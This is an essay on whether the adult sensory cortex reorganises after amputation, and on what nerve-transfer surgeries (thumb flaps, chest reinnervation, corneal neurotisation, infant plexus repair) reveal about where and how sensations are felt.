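In *Against cortical reorganisation*, the neuroscientist Tamar Makin, a co-author of that experiment, and the neurologist John Krakauer argue more generally that no known case counts as reorganisation. They use the word only when an area receives a new input, the area processes that input in a way it could not before, and the result affects what the person or animal does. Strengthening an existing connection counts as plasticity, but not as reorganisation. They think the usual way of drawing maps has made many cases look like reorganisation.

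Suppose a site in S1 has a response of 10 when something touches finger A and 3 when something touches finger B. A "winner-takes-all" map, which assigns each site to its strongest input, assigns this one to A. If A is then amputated, B becomes the strongest input and the map reassigns the site to B, even though the site's response to B is still 3.

| Situation | Response to A | Response to B | Finger shown on the map |
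|---|---|---|---|
| Both fingers present | 10 | 3 | A |
| Both fingers present, but the experimenter tests only B | Not tested | 3 | B |
| A amputated, input from B unchanged | None | 3 | B |
| A amputated, input from B strengthened | None | 6 | B |

The map looks the same in the last three rows, although the cells have changed in only one of them. Comparing B's response before and after the amputation, regardless of which finger produces the strongest response, would show whether B has gained anything. Even a rise from 3 to 6 would mean only that an existing connection had become stronger.

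B's hidden input to A's site need not produce a feeling in A. In the example, touching B before the amputation already caused a response of 3 at A's site and a much larger response at B's own site, and the person felt the touch only in B. If neither response changes after the amputation, there's no reason for the person to start feeling the touch in A.

Wesselink, Sanders and colleagues tested the argument in people by numbing healthy volunteers' index fingers with a local anaesthetic (*Malleability of the cortical hand map following a finger nerve block*, 2022). The volunteers normally identified the direction of a grating's ridges on the fingertip 98% of the time, but only 53% of the time under the anaesthetic, which is close to guessing. A powerful MRI scanner recorded activity in S1 while something touched each finger and while the volunteers tapped their fingers. Each volunteer also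 had a session without the anaesthetic.

When Wesselink and colleagues left the numbed index finger out of their maps, as one would after an amputation, the thumb and middle finger seemed to take over its territory. But the same thing happened when they left the index finger out of the data from the normal session, when all the volunteers' fingers were working. When they left it out of both sessions, the anaesthetic had no significant effect on how much territory the neighbouring fingers held. The average response to touching those fingers did not rise in the index finger's territory either.

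The cortex did change in other ways. Across the territories of the four unblocked fingers, the preference for one finger over the others fell by about 22%. To reproduce the results, a computer model had to remove the index finger's signals, lower responsiveness generally by about 25%, and raise it by about the same amount in the index finger's own territory. An anaesthetic lasts only hours, so the experiment can't rule out slower changes.

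Makin and Krakauer accept that slower changes happen in monkeys, but attribute them to the strengthening of existing connections and, for the chin responses in macaques, mainly to changes in the brainstem. They also point out that the lip's input to a macaque's hand area is much weaker than its input to the normal face area, and that in people with both hands, the hand area already carries some information about which part of the face is moving.

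### Maps of a hand that is gone

An experimenter can't touch a missing hand, so for years nobody included it in the comparison. But many amputees can try to move their phantom fingers. Kikkert, Kolasinski and colleagues (2016) used these attempted movements in *Revealing the neural fingerprints of a missing hand* and found that S1 keeps separate areas for the individual fingers for decades after a person loses an arm. Makin and Krakauer reproduce the map of one man who had lost his hand more than 30 years earlier. Later work found the normal relationships between fingers even in the few amputees who had no phantom sensations. After a hand transplant, touching the new hand activated the old hand area about as strongly as in people who had never lost a hand.

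All these experiments compared amputees with other people. An amputee's map might resemble the average hand map and still differ from the one that person had before surgery. Testing this required scanning the same people before and after amputation.

### Three people before and after surgery

Schone, Maimon-Mor and colleagues (2025), in *Stable cortical body maps before and after arm amputation*, did this with three adults. In seven years of recruiting, they found 18 people who were about to lose a hand, scanned six before surgery, and completed the full set of scans with three. One had a fast-growing malformation of the blood vessels in the upper arm, one had a tumour, and one had a rare syndrome that had caused multiple fractures in the arm. All three could still move every finger to some extent.

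Each patient had two scans before the amputation and further scans three and six months after it. One returned after a year and a half and another after five years. Sixteen people with both arms had four scans over a similar six-month period, to show how much a map varies between sessions without an amputation. In the scanner, participants tapped one finger at a time when a bar flashed on a screen, or pursed their lips or curled their toes. Before surgery, the patients tapped the affected hand's fingers in the air, to resemble the phantom tapping they would do later. After surgery, they tried to move the same fingers. Trying to move them differed from imagining the movement, because it contracted muscles in the stump and activated the hand area in a way that imagining did not.

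Schone and colleagues divided a strip of S1 into 49 segments and calculated the centre of each finger's activity along it. In all three patients, the centres moved no more over six months than they did in people who kept both arms. The fine pattern of activity for each finger also persisted, with correlations of 0.68 to 0.91 between the patterns before surgery and those six months after.

In a stricter test, a computer program was trained to tell pairs of fingers apart using scans from before the amputation, then tested on phantom fingers in the later scans. The test was also run in reverse, training on the later scans and testing on the earlier ones. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. At the final scans, the program scored 89% for the patient last seen after six months, about 90% for the one seen after a year and a half, and 67% for the one seen after five years. The patient with the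 lowest score had poor control of the fingers and a less distinct finger map even before surgery.

The lip area did not expand into the hand area. The centre of lip activity stayed within the normal range, and so did the amount of lip activity in the hand area at the final scans. In one patient, the patterns for the lips and thumb became more different at six months, the opposite of what a takeover would produce, but this change had disappeared by five years. The three patients' maps also resembled those of 26 people who had lost an arm an average of 23.5 years earlier, which suggests that a takeover doesn't simply need more time. Schone and colleagues also showed that leaving the missing hand out of a winner-takes-all comparison can make it look as though a takeover has happened when it hasn't.

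Two patients' fingers were harder to tell apart in the map at their last scan, and at six months two had lost some finger information relative to the intact hand. These effects were small, and Schone and colleagues did not correct for multiple comparisons, but a small real loss would be hard to detect with three patients. MRI at this resolution could also miss shifts as small as those Merzenich measured in monkeys, though it is unlikely to miss one as large as Pons found in macaques.

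### Godde's objections

In *Adult human cortex does not reorganize after amputation*, Askham (2025) reports two objections from Ben Godde, a neuroscientist at Constructor University. The first is that the patients' maps were driven by movement, whereas the monkeys' maps were driven by touch. When someone tries to move a finger, signals from the brain's movement areas reach S1 even if nothing arrives from the hand. A map that depends on those signals could stay the same even if the response to touch changed. Godde's second objection is that the patients had had serious arm problems for some time, so their maps might have changed before the first scan.

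Makin replied that pursing the lips also stimulates touch receptors in the lips, so the scans would have shown any spread of the lips' territory. This is a good answer for the lips, and earlier comparisons that used touch also found no expansion of the face area in adult amputees. It doesn't answer the objection for the hand, because nobody can map touch on a missing hand, and Schone and colleagues conclude that signals from elsewhere in the brain can maintain the map. The scans show that the finger pattern is still available, but not that every connection that once carried touch is intact.

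The possibility that the hand area had already changed before surgery is less worrying. Hand activity at that point was within the normal range in all three patients, though the one with poor finger control had an unusually indistinct map. Any early takeover would have had to leave the hand map otherwise normal.

Godde also considers it a functional change whenever unmasking alters a cell's response to touch. Makin and Krakauer would call this plasticity. That part of the disagreement is mostly about words. Whether the rest of the brain ever comes to process activity in the hand area as a signal from the face is a factual question, and nothing in these scans suggests that it does.

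Weber and colleagues (2026) found altered finger maps after nerve repair, but they think this is compatible with stable maps after amputation. The cortical circuits could be stable in both cases, with the finger maps altered only because the repaired nerves deliver misdirected signals. However, *Global remapping of the sensory homunculus emerges early in childhood development* (2026) reports that in people born without a hand, the cortical area that would normally serve it responds more than usual to the feet, legs, torso, arm and lower face. The effect did not differ in size between children and adults. A stable hand area may therefore depend on having once had a hand.

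### Does the map explain phantom pain?

If the face doesn't take over the hand area, a takeover can't cause phantom pain. But the evidence on pain is more mixed than the evidence on maps. A 2015 paper from Makin's group, *Reassessing cortical reorganization in the primary sensorimotor cortex following arm amputation*, found that amputees' lip area was on average 7.8 mm closer to the foot area on the side of the brain that had served the missing hand than on the other side. The lip area had shifted towards the hand area without entering it, and the size of the shift was unrelated to phantom pain. The lack of a relationship with pain is hard to reconcile with Flor's correlation of 0.93. The shift itself is hard to reconcile with the stable lip areas of the three patients in the 2025 study, unless it takes years or comes from how some amputees use their mouths and remaining hand.

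The older account still has supporters. *Clinical manifestation of regional abnormal cortical plasticity*, a 2026 review, repeats that the extent of cortical reorganisation correlates with the intensity of phantom pain. *The Efficacy of Therapies for Phantom Limb Pain in Amputees*, a 2026 review of seven studies, finds that successful treatments tended to accompany measurable changes in the cortex. In *Ipsilateral inhibitory rTMS restores interhemispheric motor cortex balance* (2026), two amputees had enlarged maps of the stump's muscles in the movement area of the cortex. After magnetic stimulation of the brain, the maps became more normal as the pain decreased.

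None of this shows that the map causes the pain. Someone whose stump hurts less may also move it differently, and that alone could change a map of its muscles. The magnetic stimulation experiment didn't map S1, and its authors acknowledge that it can't distinguish between the two accounts.

Schone favours the explanation that phantom pain starts in the cut nerves. In a University of Cambridge statement, he says that a cut nerve with no tissue to connect to can form a thickened mass and send disordered signals to the brain. If the hand area is intact, the patient would feel those signals in the missing hand, as Müller's account of phantom pain would predict. One of the three patients had her nerves grafted to new muscle or skin during the amputation, and she no longer has pain. The other two had standard surgery and still have pain. This comparison of one patient with two is only a hint, particularly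 as they had different diseases.

In the two patients who still had pain after surgery, the quality of the pain changed from burning to cold pricking and itching, even though their maps of the fingers and lips stayed much the same. Juan de los Reyes Aguilar, a neurophysiologist at Spain's national hospital for paraplegics, suggests in Science Media Centre Spain's *The “body map” integrated into the brain does not change* (2025) that either the signals from the cut nerves or the excitability of the cortex had changed.

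### Stimulating the hand area directly

A brain scan can show that the hand area is active when an amputee tries to move a phantom finger, but not what the activity feels like. Researchers can test this by stimulating the area with electrodes. In 2016, Sharlene Flesher and colleagues reported on a man with a long-standing spinal cord injury who had two small arrays of electrodes in the hand area of S1. Stimulation produced touch sensations only in his numb hand. Different electrodes produced sensations in different parts of the hand, in an orderly arrangement, and some of these sensations felt like natural pressure.

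This is the best evidence that activity in the hand area is still felt in the hand, because the experimenters caused the activity and the man reported where he felt it. De los Reyes Aguilar expects more reorganisation after a spinal injury than after an amputation, since an amputee's surviving nerves can still send signals to the cortex. If he is right, the paralysed man was a harder test of stability than an amputee would be. The man could still see his hand, which may help to preserve the feeling of one. But a visible hand is not essential, since stimulating the cortex or cut nerves of amputees also produces phantom sensations.

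The quality of a sensation is harder to control than its location. In *Conveying tactile object characteristics through customized intracortical microstimulation* (2025), three men paralyzed in all four limbs adjusted the stimulation themselves, without knowing what the controls did, to create a suitable feeling for each of several virtual objects. The feelings they described suited the objects and were often vivid, such as warm fur for a cat and something cool and round for an apple. Later, without seeing the objects, they matched the stimulation patterns to the correct objects more often than expected by chance, and they were more likely to confuse objects that would feel alike.

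If stimulating S1 can produce coolness, a person can feel cool without any signal from a cold receptor. But the men were looking at an apple when they designed its sensation, and the researchers accept that sight contributed to what they felt. The matching test is better evidence because the men did it without the picture. They could tell the patterns apart in a way that fitted the objects, but they may have relied on texture or rhythm without feeling any difference in temperature.

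*Biomimetic stimulation patterns drive natural artificial touch percepts using intracortical microstimulation* (2025) reports a more direct comparison in three people with spinal injuries in the neck who still had some feeling in part of the hand. The experimenters pressed on that skin, then stimulated S1 with a plain pattern and with one that imitated the rise and fall of natural nerve activity. Participants chose the pattern that felt more like the press. In the simpler version of the test, which varied the current on a single electrode, the imitative pattern felt closer on 32% of the electrodes.

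The timing of activity in S1 therefore affects how natural a touch feels, at least at some sites. This supports one of the two explanations for the epilepsy patients' artificial sensations, that their electrodes excited the cortex in an unnatural pattern. But on most electrodes, the more natural pattern had no clear advantage. Either it was still too crude an imitation of normal activity, or how natural a touch feels also depends on which cells the current reaches.

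### A stable map and a stable quality

A finger map shows how activity differs between fingers. It does not show how touch differs from cold or pain, and the participants in Schone and colleagues' study only made movements. The same map would be compatible with any quality a person might feel in those fingers. A map can also change while the felt quality stays the same, since touch still felt like touch to the patients with repaired nerves, whose maps had changed.

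For felt location, the results favour dominance, because activity in the hand area still leads to a feeling in the hand after the hand's own signals have stopped. For felt quality, the stimulation results support the narrower conclusion that S1 can produce pressure and other touch-like feelings without signals from the skin. They don't show that S1 would turn signals from another kind of receptor into touch, because an electrode doesn't replace one kind of receptor with another.

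Amputation also can't settle whether the label lies in the nerve or in its target. The fibres that once served the hand still lead to the hand area, so either could give a phantom sensation its character. Everyone in the stimulation experiments had also felt with their hands for years before the injury, so the cortex could have acquired its role from that experience, as James thought it might. People born without a hand would be a better test. If stimulating the missing hand's area gave them a feeling in the foot or the lip, the felt location would have come from the signals that area received as they grew up. If they felt it in the hand they never had, that would suggest that the brain assigns the location without those signals.

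## When a nerve is moved to new skin, what is felt and where?

When a surgeon moves a working nerve to new skin, an adult usually feels a touch there as if it were on the skin the nerve used to serve. The kind of sensation still tends to fit the stimulus, so cold water feels cold even when it seems to be in the wrong place. Months or years later, some patients say the sensation has moved to where the touch really is. It is hard to establish whether the feeling itself has moved or they have only learned which location it corresponds to.

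Fibres also reach the wrong skin by accident when a cut nerve regrows, but nobody knows exactly which fibre went where. A surgeon who moves a whole nerve knows which skin it used to serve. Since the nerve's connections to the brain stay the same, at least at first, the surgeon can predict where a misplaced sensation should seem to come from.

### Crossed nerves in rats and turned skin in frogs

In a 1957 account of his work, the psychobiologist Roger Sperry describes cutting the main nerves to a young rat's left hind foot, leading them across to the right leg, and joining them to the outer ends of the right foot's nerves. The left foot's fibres then grew into the skin of the right foot. When Sperry gave the sole of the right foot an electric shock, the rat pulled back its left foot.

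The rats kept making this mistake despite long efforts to retrain them. They had the operation in the fourth week of life, before they could have had much practice at locating touches. Sperry concluded that the mechanism for locating a touch is built into the nervous system rather than learned, which conflicts with Müller's view that felt location is something like a habit. Physiologists who repeated the experiment around 1980 saw the same mistakes, and their recordings from the somatosensory cortex showed no reorganisation that could have corrected them.

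But the mistakes may reveal little about what the rats felt. A reflex in the spinal cord can pull a foot away from a painful stimulus without involving the brain. The crossed fibres still entered the left side of the cord, where they connected to the cells that withdraw the left leg. A rat might therefore have pulled back its left foot no matter where it felt the shock.

Sperry also describes an experiment in which Nancy Miner cut a flap of skin from each tadpole's trunk, severed all its nerves and put it back upside down, so that belly skin lay on the back and back skin on the belly. After the tadpoles had become frogs, tickling the grafted skin on the back made them scratch their bellies. Nerves from the back had presumably grown into this skin, but the reflex matched where the skin came from, whereas in the rats it had matched where the nerve came from.

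Sperry proposed that each patch of skin gives a chemical identity to the fibres that grow into it, and that these fibres then connect to matching cells in the spinal cord. Another of Miner's experiments fits this idea. She grafted an extra leg bud onto a frog's trunk, and trunk nerves grew into it. When the extra leg was touched, the frog kicked its normal leg or wiped that leg's knee, although those nerves would normally have produced reflexes for the belly and back.

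A tadpole's connections are still forming, so new skin can change them, but a four-week-old rat's are probably too far advanced for that. If so, a nerve could acquire its felt location from the skin early in life and keep it when a surgeon later moves the nerve. Reflexes can't confirm this because they don't show where an animal feels anything. Human patients can help because they can point to where they feel a touch.

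### Finger skin on a thumb

People who lose feeling in a thumb have trouble picking up and holding small things. Since the 1950s, surgeons have treated irreparable nerve damage in the thumb by giving it skin from a less important part of the hand, usually one side of the middle or ring finger. They cut out a patch of skin but keep its artery and nerve intact, then move it across the palm and stitch it onto the thumb. The patch still sends its signals along the finger's nerve, so a touch on the tip of the thumb produces the same signals in the brain as a touch on the side of the finger used to.

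Surgeons re-examined six of these patients for a series published in 1975, between one and eleven years after the operation. All six felt a pinprick on the transferred skin in the finger it had come from. All six also reported that the hand worked better, and the transferred skin was more sensitive to touch, pain and temperature than the thumb skin around it. They had evidently learned to use a thumb that felt, when pricked, like a different finger. (None of them could still tell two points from one on the transferred skin, though they had all been able to a few months after surgery.)

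*The Neurovascular Island Pedicle Flap* (Boe, 1979) reports more varied results in nine Danish patients, nine months to eight years after surgery. Four still felt touches to the thumb in the donor finger, three felt them in both places, and two felt them in the thumb alone. The five who felt touches at least partly in the thumb said they kept getting better at locating them, even several years after the operation. Boe considered this reorientation the most important condition for a useful thumb. He writes that all six patients who called their result good or fair had reoriented at least partly, but that can't be right, since only five patients had.

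Even the two patients with complete reorientation still felt a sudden, unexpected pain in the transferred skin as if it were in the donor finger. A pinprick is a sudden pain, so Boe's results may be closer to those of the 1975 series than they look. These two patients might have given the same answer as all six of the others if they hadn't expected the prick.

Boe calls the change "cortical reorientation", but he didn't record from anyone's cortex. The term implies that the brain's map of the hand has changed. His evidence is what patients said about touches, and those reports might have changed even if the map hadn't.

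A 1994 series is more informative about the cause because it included two versions of the operation. The surgeons reviewed 30 patients after an average of about six years. Of the 17 who had the original version, seven (41.1%) had "double sensibility", meaning they felt one touch in both the thumb and the donor finger. In the other 13, the surgeons had cut the finger's nerve and joined the piece in the transferred skin to the stump of the thumb's own nerve. Fibres from the thumb's nerve then grew into the transferred skin, which eliminated the double sensibility.

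| | Original operation | With the nerve reconnected |
|---|---|---|
| Skin on the thumb | From a finger | From a finger |
| What the patient sees and does | Touches and grips with the thumb | Touches and grips with the thumb |
| Nerve that carries the signals | The finger's | The thumb's |
| Double sensibility | 7 of 17 patients | Eliminated |

Both groups had finger skin in the same new place, and both could watch it touch things. The planned difference between them was whether the nerve had been reconnected, so this is the most likely reason that one group felt touches as if they were on a finger. If the skin determined where a touch was felt, reconnecting the nerve would have made no difference.

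Patients with the reconnected nerve were worse at telling two points apart, and this blunter feeling might have kept them from noticing a second location. But the operation doesn't have to leave the thumb's feeling very blunt. In another group of 17 patients who had the nerve reconnected, every patient could tell two points apart at a spacing of 8 mm or less.

The comparison still can't separate the effect of the nerve from the effect of its target in the brain, because swapping the nerves also swaps the parts of the cortex they lead to.

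### A missing hand on the chest

Surgeons can redirect the nerves of an amputee's lost hand to skin much further away. Todd Kuiken and colleagues in Chicago developed the operation to improve the control of motorised arms. They connected muscles in the chest to the nerves that had once moved the arm and hand. When the patient tried to close the missing hand, a chest muscle twitched, and electrodes on the skin detected the twitch and triggered the artificial hand to close.

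The sensory effect was an accident. In their first patient, the surgeons removed fat from under the chest skin to get a clearer signal, which also cut the skin's nerve supply. Sensory fibres from the arm then grew through the muscle into the numb skin. When someone touched the man's chest, he felt it in his missing hand.

In *Targeted reinnervation for enhanced prosthetic arm function in a woman with a proximal amputation*, Kuiken, Miller and colleagues (2007) report producing this effect on purpose in a 24-year-old woman who had lost her left arm in a motorcycle accident. The surgeons cut two nerves that served skin on the chest and upper arm, and joined the outer ends to the sides of the two main nerves from the hand. An 11 by 9 cm area of her chest went numb. Three months later, she felt tingling in the missing hand when the area was touched, and by five months she felt anything applied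 to the area as being on the hand.

Touching different spots on her chest felt like touch on different fingers, but the fingers were not neatly arranged. A touch at one point often seemed to be on parts of several fingers and the palm at once. The surgeons had expected her to feel only the ring and little fingers on the front of the chest, because they had joined that skin's nerve to the ulnar nerve, which serves the little-finger side of the hand. But fibres from the median nerve, which serves the thumb side, had also grown into the skin, through the muscle and more than a centimetre of tissue.

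A newer version of the operation separates the sensations of different fingers more clearly. *Restoration of Genuine Sensation and Proprioception of Individual Fingers Following Transradial Amputation*, a case series published in 2025, describes seven people who had lost a hand. Surgeons rerouted the nerves of individual fingers to the skin of the forearm, where the patients came to feel the thumb and each of the four fingers separately. The surgeons could therefore choose the finger in which a patient would feel a touch by choosing which nerve to move.

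Sensations felt mostly normal to Kuiken's patient. Warmth felt warm, cold felt cold, and she correctly told sharp from dull at 19 of 20 points. She felt all of this in her missing hand. Her threshold for noticing temperature changes was only slightly higher than on the other side of her chest. Claudia Mitchell, who had the Chicago operation after losing an arm in a motorcycle accident, told Lecci of Voice of America that she first noticed the effect when hot shower water hit her chest: "it feels like something hot is on my hand."

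This is a weaker test of the labelled line for quality than for location. A hand's nerve contains fibres for touch, warmth, cold and pain. If a fibre that signalled warmth in the hand still responds to warmth in the chest, hot water should feel hot whether the label is in the fibre, its target or the skin. Kuiken and colleagues suggest that the fibres connected with suitable end organs in the chest. A test of what fixes the quality would need a fibre that signalled touch in the hand and responded only to cold in the chest.

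Touch was the exception. It still felt like tingling instead of ordinary pressure, and pressing harder made the tingling stronger. This might be because some touch fibres lacked their proper end organs. The fingertips have many Meissner corpuscles, but hairy skin like that of the chest has none, so some touch fibres must have ended in something else. But tingling is also common when a nerve regrows into its own skin. *Creation of a biological sensorimotor interface for bionic reconstruction*, a 2024 paper, gives a more optimistic account of such operations in general, describing the restored sensation as similar in quality to the skin's original sensation.

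Kuiken's team had worried that the brain might gradually come to attribute the new sensations to the chest. Team member Paul Marasco told Reuters Health that it was somewhat surprising that this hadn't happened (Hearing Review, 2007). The feeling had stayed in the hand for four years in the first patient and one year in the second. The woman's hand nerves had gone about 18 months without any skin to serve before their fibres reached the chest, but she still felt the sensations in her hand.

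Scientific American's *Rewiring the Human Arm* describes how Marasco and Kuiken then looked for the corresponding activity in the cortex of rats. All the rats had lost a forelimb, and some also had the limb's nerves redirected to nearby skin. Thirteen weeks later, in the rats with only an amputation, the area of S1 that normally responds to the forepaw was almost inactive, and its few active sites responded to large areas of the shoulder. In the rats with redirected nerves, much of the forepaw area was active, and most of its sites responded to small patches of skin near the end of the stump.

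In the rats, the redirected nerve still led to the forepaw area of the cortex, so touching the nerve's new skin activated that area again. A similar preserved connection would explain the human patient's feelings more simply than Scientific American does when it attributes them to a cortex that "had reorganized". In most of these rats, some forepaw sites also responded to the whiskers, lower lip or hind limb, but these extra responses don't explain a feeling in the missing hand. The rats also couldn't report whether their stumps felt like paws.

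### Water in the eye, cold in the ear

The location and quality of a sensation are easier to tell apart when a nerve is transferred to the cornea, the transparent front of the eye. The cornea has one of the densest supplies of nerve endings in the body. If infection or surgery destroys them, the patient no longer notices small injuries and the surface heals badly, which can cause blindness. Surgeons can restore some feeling with a nerve from nearby skin, often the supratrochlear nerve, which serves part of the forehead and scalp, or the great auricular nerve, which serves the earlobe.

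The donor nerve often can't reach the eye, so surgeons bridge the gap with a length of nerve from the leg. Patients shouldn't feel anything in the leg as a result, because the fibres in the graft die and leave only their tubes. New fibres from the donor nerve grow along these tubes at about a millimetre a day, according to *Minimally Invasive, Maximally Successful* (McGuigan, 2015).

The operation works well. Catapano, Fung and colleagues (2019), in *Treatment of neurotrophic keratopathy with minimally invasive corneal neurotisation*, followed 16 patients who had it on 19 eyes. They tested the eyes with a nylon thread, which presses more gently the longer it is. Before surgery the patients could feel hardly anything, scoring 0.8 mm on average. At the last visit they could feel a thread nearly 50 mm long, out of a maximum of 60 mm.

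At first, however, many of these sensations seem to be somewhere other than the eye. Dragnea, Krolo and colleagues (2023), in *Corneal Neurotization*, report that when a doctor rinses the eye, some patients feel cold in the earlobe if the donor nerve came from there, or in the scalp if it was the supratrochlear nerve. A sensation can therefore have the right quality but seem to be in the wrong place.

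Cold-sensing fibres from the earlobe have most likely grown into the eye. They respond to cool liquid there as they once responded to cold air on the ear, and the brain receives the same signal as before. The person therefore correctly feels cold, but feels it in the ear, where the fibres used to end. As with the chest, this does not show that a fibre can acquire a new quality, because cold-sensing fibres are still responding to cold.

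Dragnea and colleagues say that the misplaced feelings usually resolve at around six months. McGuigan describes the same change in a Toronto team's patients, who at first felt a touch on the cornea as a touch on the skin of the donor nerve, but over the next few months came to perceive it as a true corneal sensation. Four of the five were children, who generally adapt better than adults to a repaired nerve. The new fibres arrive not long before six months, so the wrong location may last only a short time in these patients.

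The phrase "true corneal sensation" could mean that the quality of the sensation changed as well as its place. A touch on a healthy cornea normally feels like irritation, quite unlike a touch on the forehead. If patients first felt a light touch on the forehead and later felt something scratchy in the eye, the felt quality would have changed even though the fibres had kept their connections to the brain. If they felt the same light touch throughout and only its place changed, the sensation from the nerve would have kept its original quality. The published descriptions concentrate on place, so someone would need to ask these patients what kind of touch they felt at each stage to find out which happened.

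Catapano and colleagues also recorded one patient's brain activity with magnetoencephalography, which detects the weak magnetic fields that active nerve cells produce. Dragnea and colleagues report that the patient's right eye was numb and that surgeons had connected it to the supratrochlear nerve on the left side of the forehead. This arrangement makes the two possible routes easier to tell apart, because signals from a healthy right eye go mainly to the left somatosensory cortex, while those from the left forehead go mainly to the right.

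Right after surgery, touching the right eye produced no detectable response. Eight months later, it produced a response in the right somatosensory cortex, in the area that receives signals from the left forehead. So the signals still went to the donor nerve's old target, not to the cortex that once served the right eye. By this stage, most patients no longer feel the touch in the wrong place.

This also weakens another explanation for the improvement, that some of the eye's original nerves grow back. If those nerves had carried the signals, the left side of the brain should have responded. The recording comes from only one patient, and it would be most significant if he felt the touches in his eye that day, because the brain would then have assigned a new location to activity in the same area of cortex. If he still felt them on his forehead, the recording would be another example of a nerve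 and its target keeping their old felt location.

### Does the feeling move, or only the judgement?

The doubt about retraining after a nerve repair applies here too. A woman whose earlobe nerve was moved to her cornea may say after six months that she feels the rinse in her eye, even though the cold still seems to be in her ear and she has only learned what it means. She can see the doctor lean over with the liquid, so she could give the right answer almost without thinking.

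Patients' answers also depend on how the doctor words the question. A patient who feels a nylon thread touching the cornea as a touch on the scalp might truthfully answer no when asked whether the eye can feel it. Dragnea and colleagues think this may be why some patients appear to have no corneal feeling a year after surgery, although a microscope shows nerves in the cornea. If they are right, some misplaced sensations last well beyond six months and go unrecorded.

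One way to separate feeling from judgement is to remove clues about where the stimulus is, as sudden pains did by accident for Boe's patients. The patients felt an expected touch on the thumb there, or said they did, but felt unexpected pain in the donor finger. This suggests that the old location had survived and that the patients corrected for it when they had time. However, pain and light touch use different fibres, so the brain might instead have relearned the location of touch but not pain.

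*Chronic Use of a Sensitized Bionic Hand Does Not Remap the Sense of Touch* (Ortiz-Catalan, Mastinu and colleagues, 2020) reports a much more systematic test in three people who had lost an arm above the elbow. Each had an artificial arm anchored to the bone and a cuff of electrodes around one of the nerves that had served the hand. A sensor in the artificial thumb switched on one of the electrodes whenever the thumb touched something. The surgeons couldn't choose where the participants felt the stimulation, because that depended on which fibres lay nearest the electrode. One participant felt it on the little-finger side of the palm, another near the base of the thumb and the third on the tip of the middle finger.

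The participants wore the arm for an average of 13 to 18 hours a day and received 20 minutes to an hour of stimulation daily. Every time they gripped a cup, they could see the thumb touch it and feel the touch somewhere else on the hand. If seeing and feeling a touch together could move the felt location, the feeling should have drifted towards the sensor.

The place where the sensation was felt didn't move in 28 months for one participant, or in eight and ten months for the other two. The researchers stimulated the nerve directly through several electrodes in random order and asked the participants where they felt each sensation. The answers usually differed by a millimetre or less between sessions, and the small shifts had no consistent direction. Because the signal came straight from an electrode, the participants couldn't answer by looking at what the thumb was touching.

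In the University of Chicago's *Even after long-term exposure, bionic touch does not remap the brain*, Sliman Bensmaia, a senior member of the team, concluded that surgeons must place the electrodes correctly the first time, because "There are no do-overs here." Ortiz-Catalan and colleagues are more cautious in the paper. They suggest that the participants may not have looked at the hand often enough, or that the mismatch may have been easy to ignore because all the fingers tend to touch an object at about the same time. They think the second explanation is unlikely, since two of the three participants felt the stimulation away from the fingertips. They leave open whether deliberately pairing each pulse with the sight of the correct spot would work better than daily life did.

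These participants reported no change in up to 28 months, which seems to contradict the reports of cornea patients, who usually notice a change in about six. Differences in testing may account for much of this. Cornea patients can see the rinse liquid and their eyelids move, cues that are absent when a pulse is applied to the nerve. People with repaired hand nerves also felt electrical stimulation in the old locations, even though their nerve fibres had new endings in the skin. The groups differ in other ways too, particularly in that many cornea patients are young and a cornea is a living part of the body.

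This evidence leaves open whether patients who report a corrected location feel the touch there or only judge that it is there. Sight can change where a touch is felt, as in the rubber hand illusion. A patient who expects a touch on the thumb might also feel it there, but feel an unexpected touch in the finger. On this view, the adult nerve supplies a default location that sight and expectation can temporarily override. That fits the sudden pains and the artificial hand, but it doesn't settle whether any adult's default has ever changed.

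A better experiment on the cornea would use the kind of surprise that Boe's patients happened to describe. An experimenter could cool either the cornea or the donor nerve's original skin, in random order, while the patient's eyes are closed, and ask the patient to say immediately which was cooled. A patient who had only learned to correct the location should make more mistakes when hurried. But a patient who never confused the two might be relying on the urge to blink, so the experimenter would also have to ask where the cold seemed to be.

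### Nerves repaired in infancy

Even if adults keep the old default, a newborn might not have one yet. A difficult birth can injure a baby's brachial plexus, the network of nerves between the neck and the arm. In the worst cases, the nerve roots tear out of the spinal cord. Surgeons can't easily reattach them, so they may instead connect the arm's nerves to a working nerve from elsewhere, such as one that runs between the ribs. Signals from the arm then enter the cord at a level that normally receives signals from the chest.

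*Surgically Restored Sensation After Severe Brachial Plexus Injury in Neonates* (Trifiletti, 2002) summarises Anand and Birch's study of 24 people, aged 3 to 23 when examined, who had this injury as newborns. Twenty had surgery, most before their first birthday, and 18 recovered at least some feeling. The four who had no surgery still felt nothing in the arm and hand. Those with feeling could accurately locate a painful stimulus, and none of the 24 reported lasting pain in the limb. People injured as adults usually recover little sensation and often have chronic pain.

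If a surgeon had reconnected an arm nerve to its own root, we would expect the patient to locate touch on the arm accurately. This accuracy is surprising only where the signals now travel through a nerve from elsewhere. Activity in what would have been a chest nerve then comes to feel like something in the arm, which would be deference for felt location. Anand and Birch attributed the accuracy to changes in the central nervous system, and Trifiletti also thinks such changes must have occurred. Neither needs to assume that a child first felt touches on the arm as if they were on the chest and then unlearned this. A baby who has the operation at a few months old may acquire a felt location for those fibres while first learning to use the arm.

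Some children do less well. *Awareness of Diminished Sensibility and Pain in the Hand* refers to tests of fifty children with birth injuries to the top two roots of the plexus, some of whom had had surgery. They were worse than normal at locating touches on the thumb and index finger. Pointing to a painful spot on an arm is easier than locating a light touch on a fingertip, so the two sets of results can both be right. But an infant's brain doesn't always correct the error.

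Sperry's rats were also young, and they never corrected their errors. But a four-week-old rat has already been weaned, so its nervous system is more mature than a newborn baby's. Sperry was also mostly observing a reflex, whereas a child who can point can show where they feel a sensation. Trifiletti suspects that this kind of recovery stops being possible at some point after the age of three, but nobody has established when.

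### Erotic feeling in forearm skin

The operations described so far mostly move nerves between places with the same basic sensations. People can feel touch, warmth, cold and pain in the fingers, chest and earlobe, so even when the felt location stays with the nerve, it is hard to tell whether a distinctive quality does too. Genital nerves allow a better test, because a touch on the genitals can have an erotic quality that a similar touch on the forearm normally lacks.

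Surgeons who construct a penis, most often for transgender men, commonly build it from a large piece of forearm skin. At Ghent University Hospital, surgeons join the nerves in this skin to a nerve from the groin and to one of the two main nerves of the clitoris. As with a graft to the cornea, the old fibres in the forearm skin die and fibres from the new nerves grow in. Many patients report erotic feeling from the new penis, which would be expected if the quality depends on the genital nerve or the part of the brain it leads to. If the quality depended on the skin, a touch there should feel like a touch on the arm.

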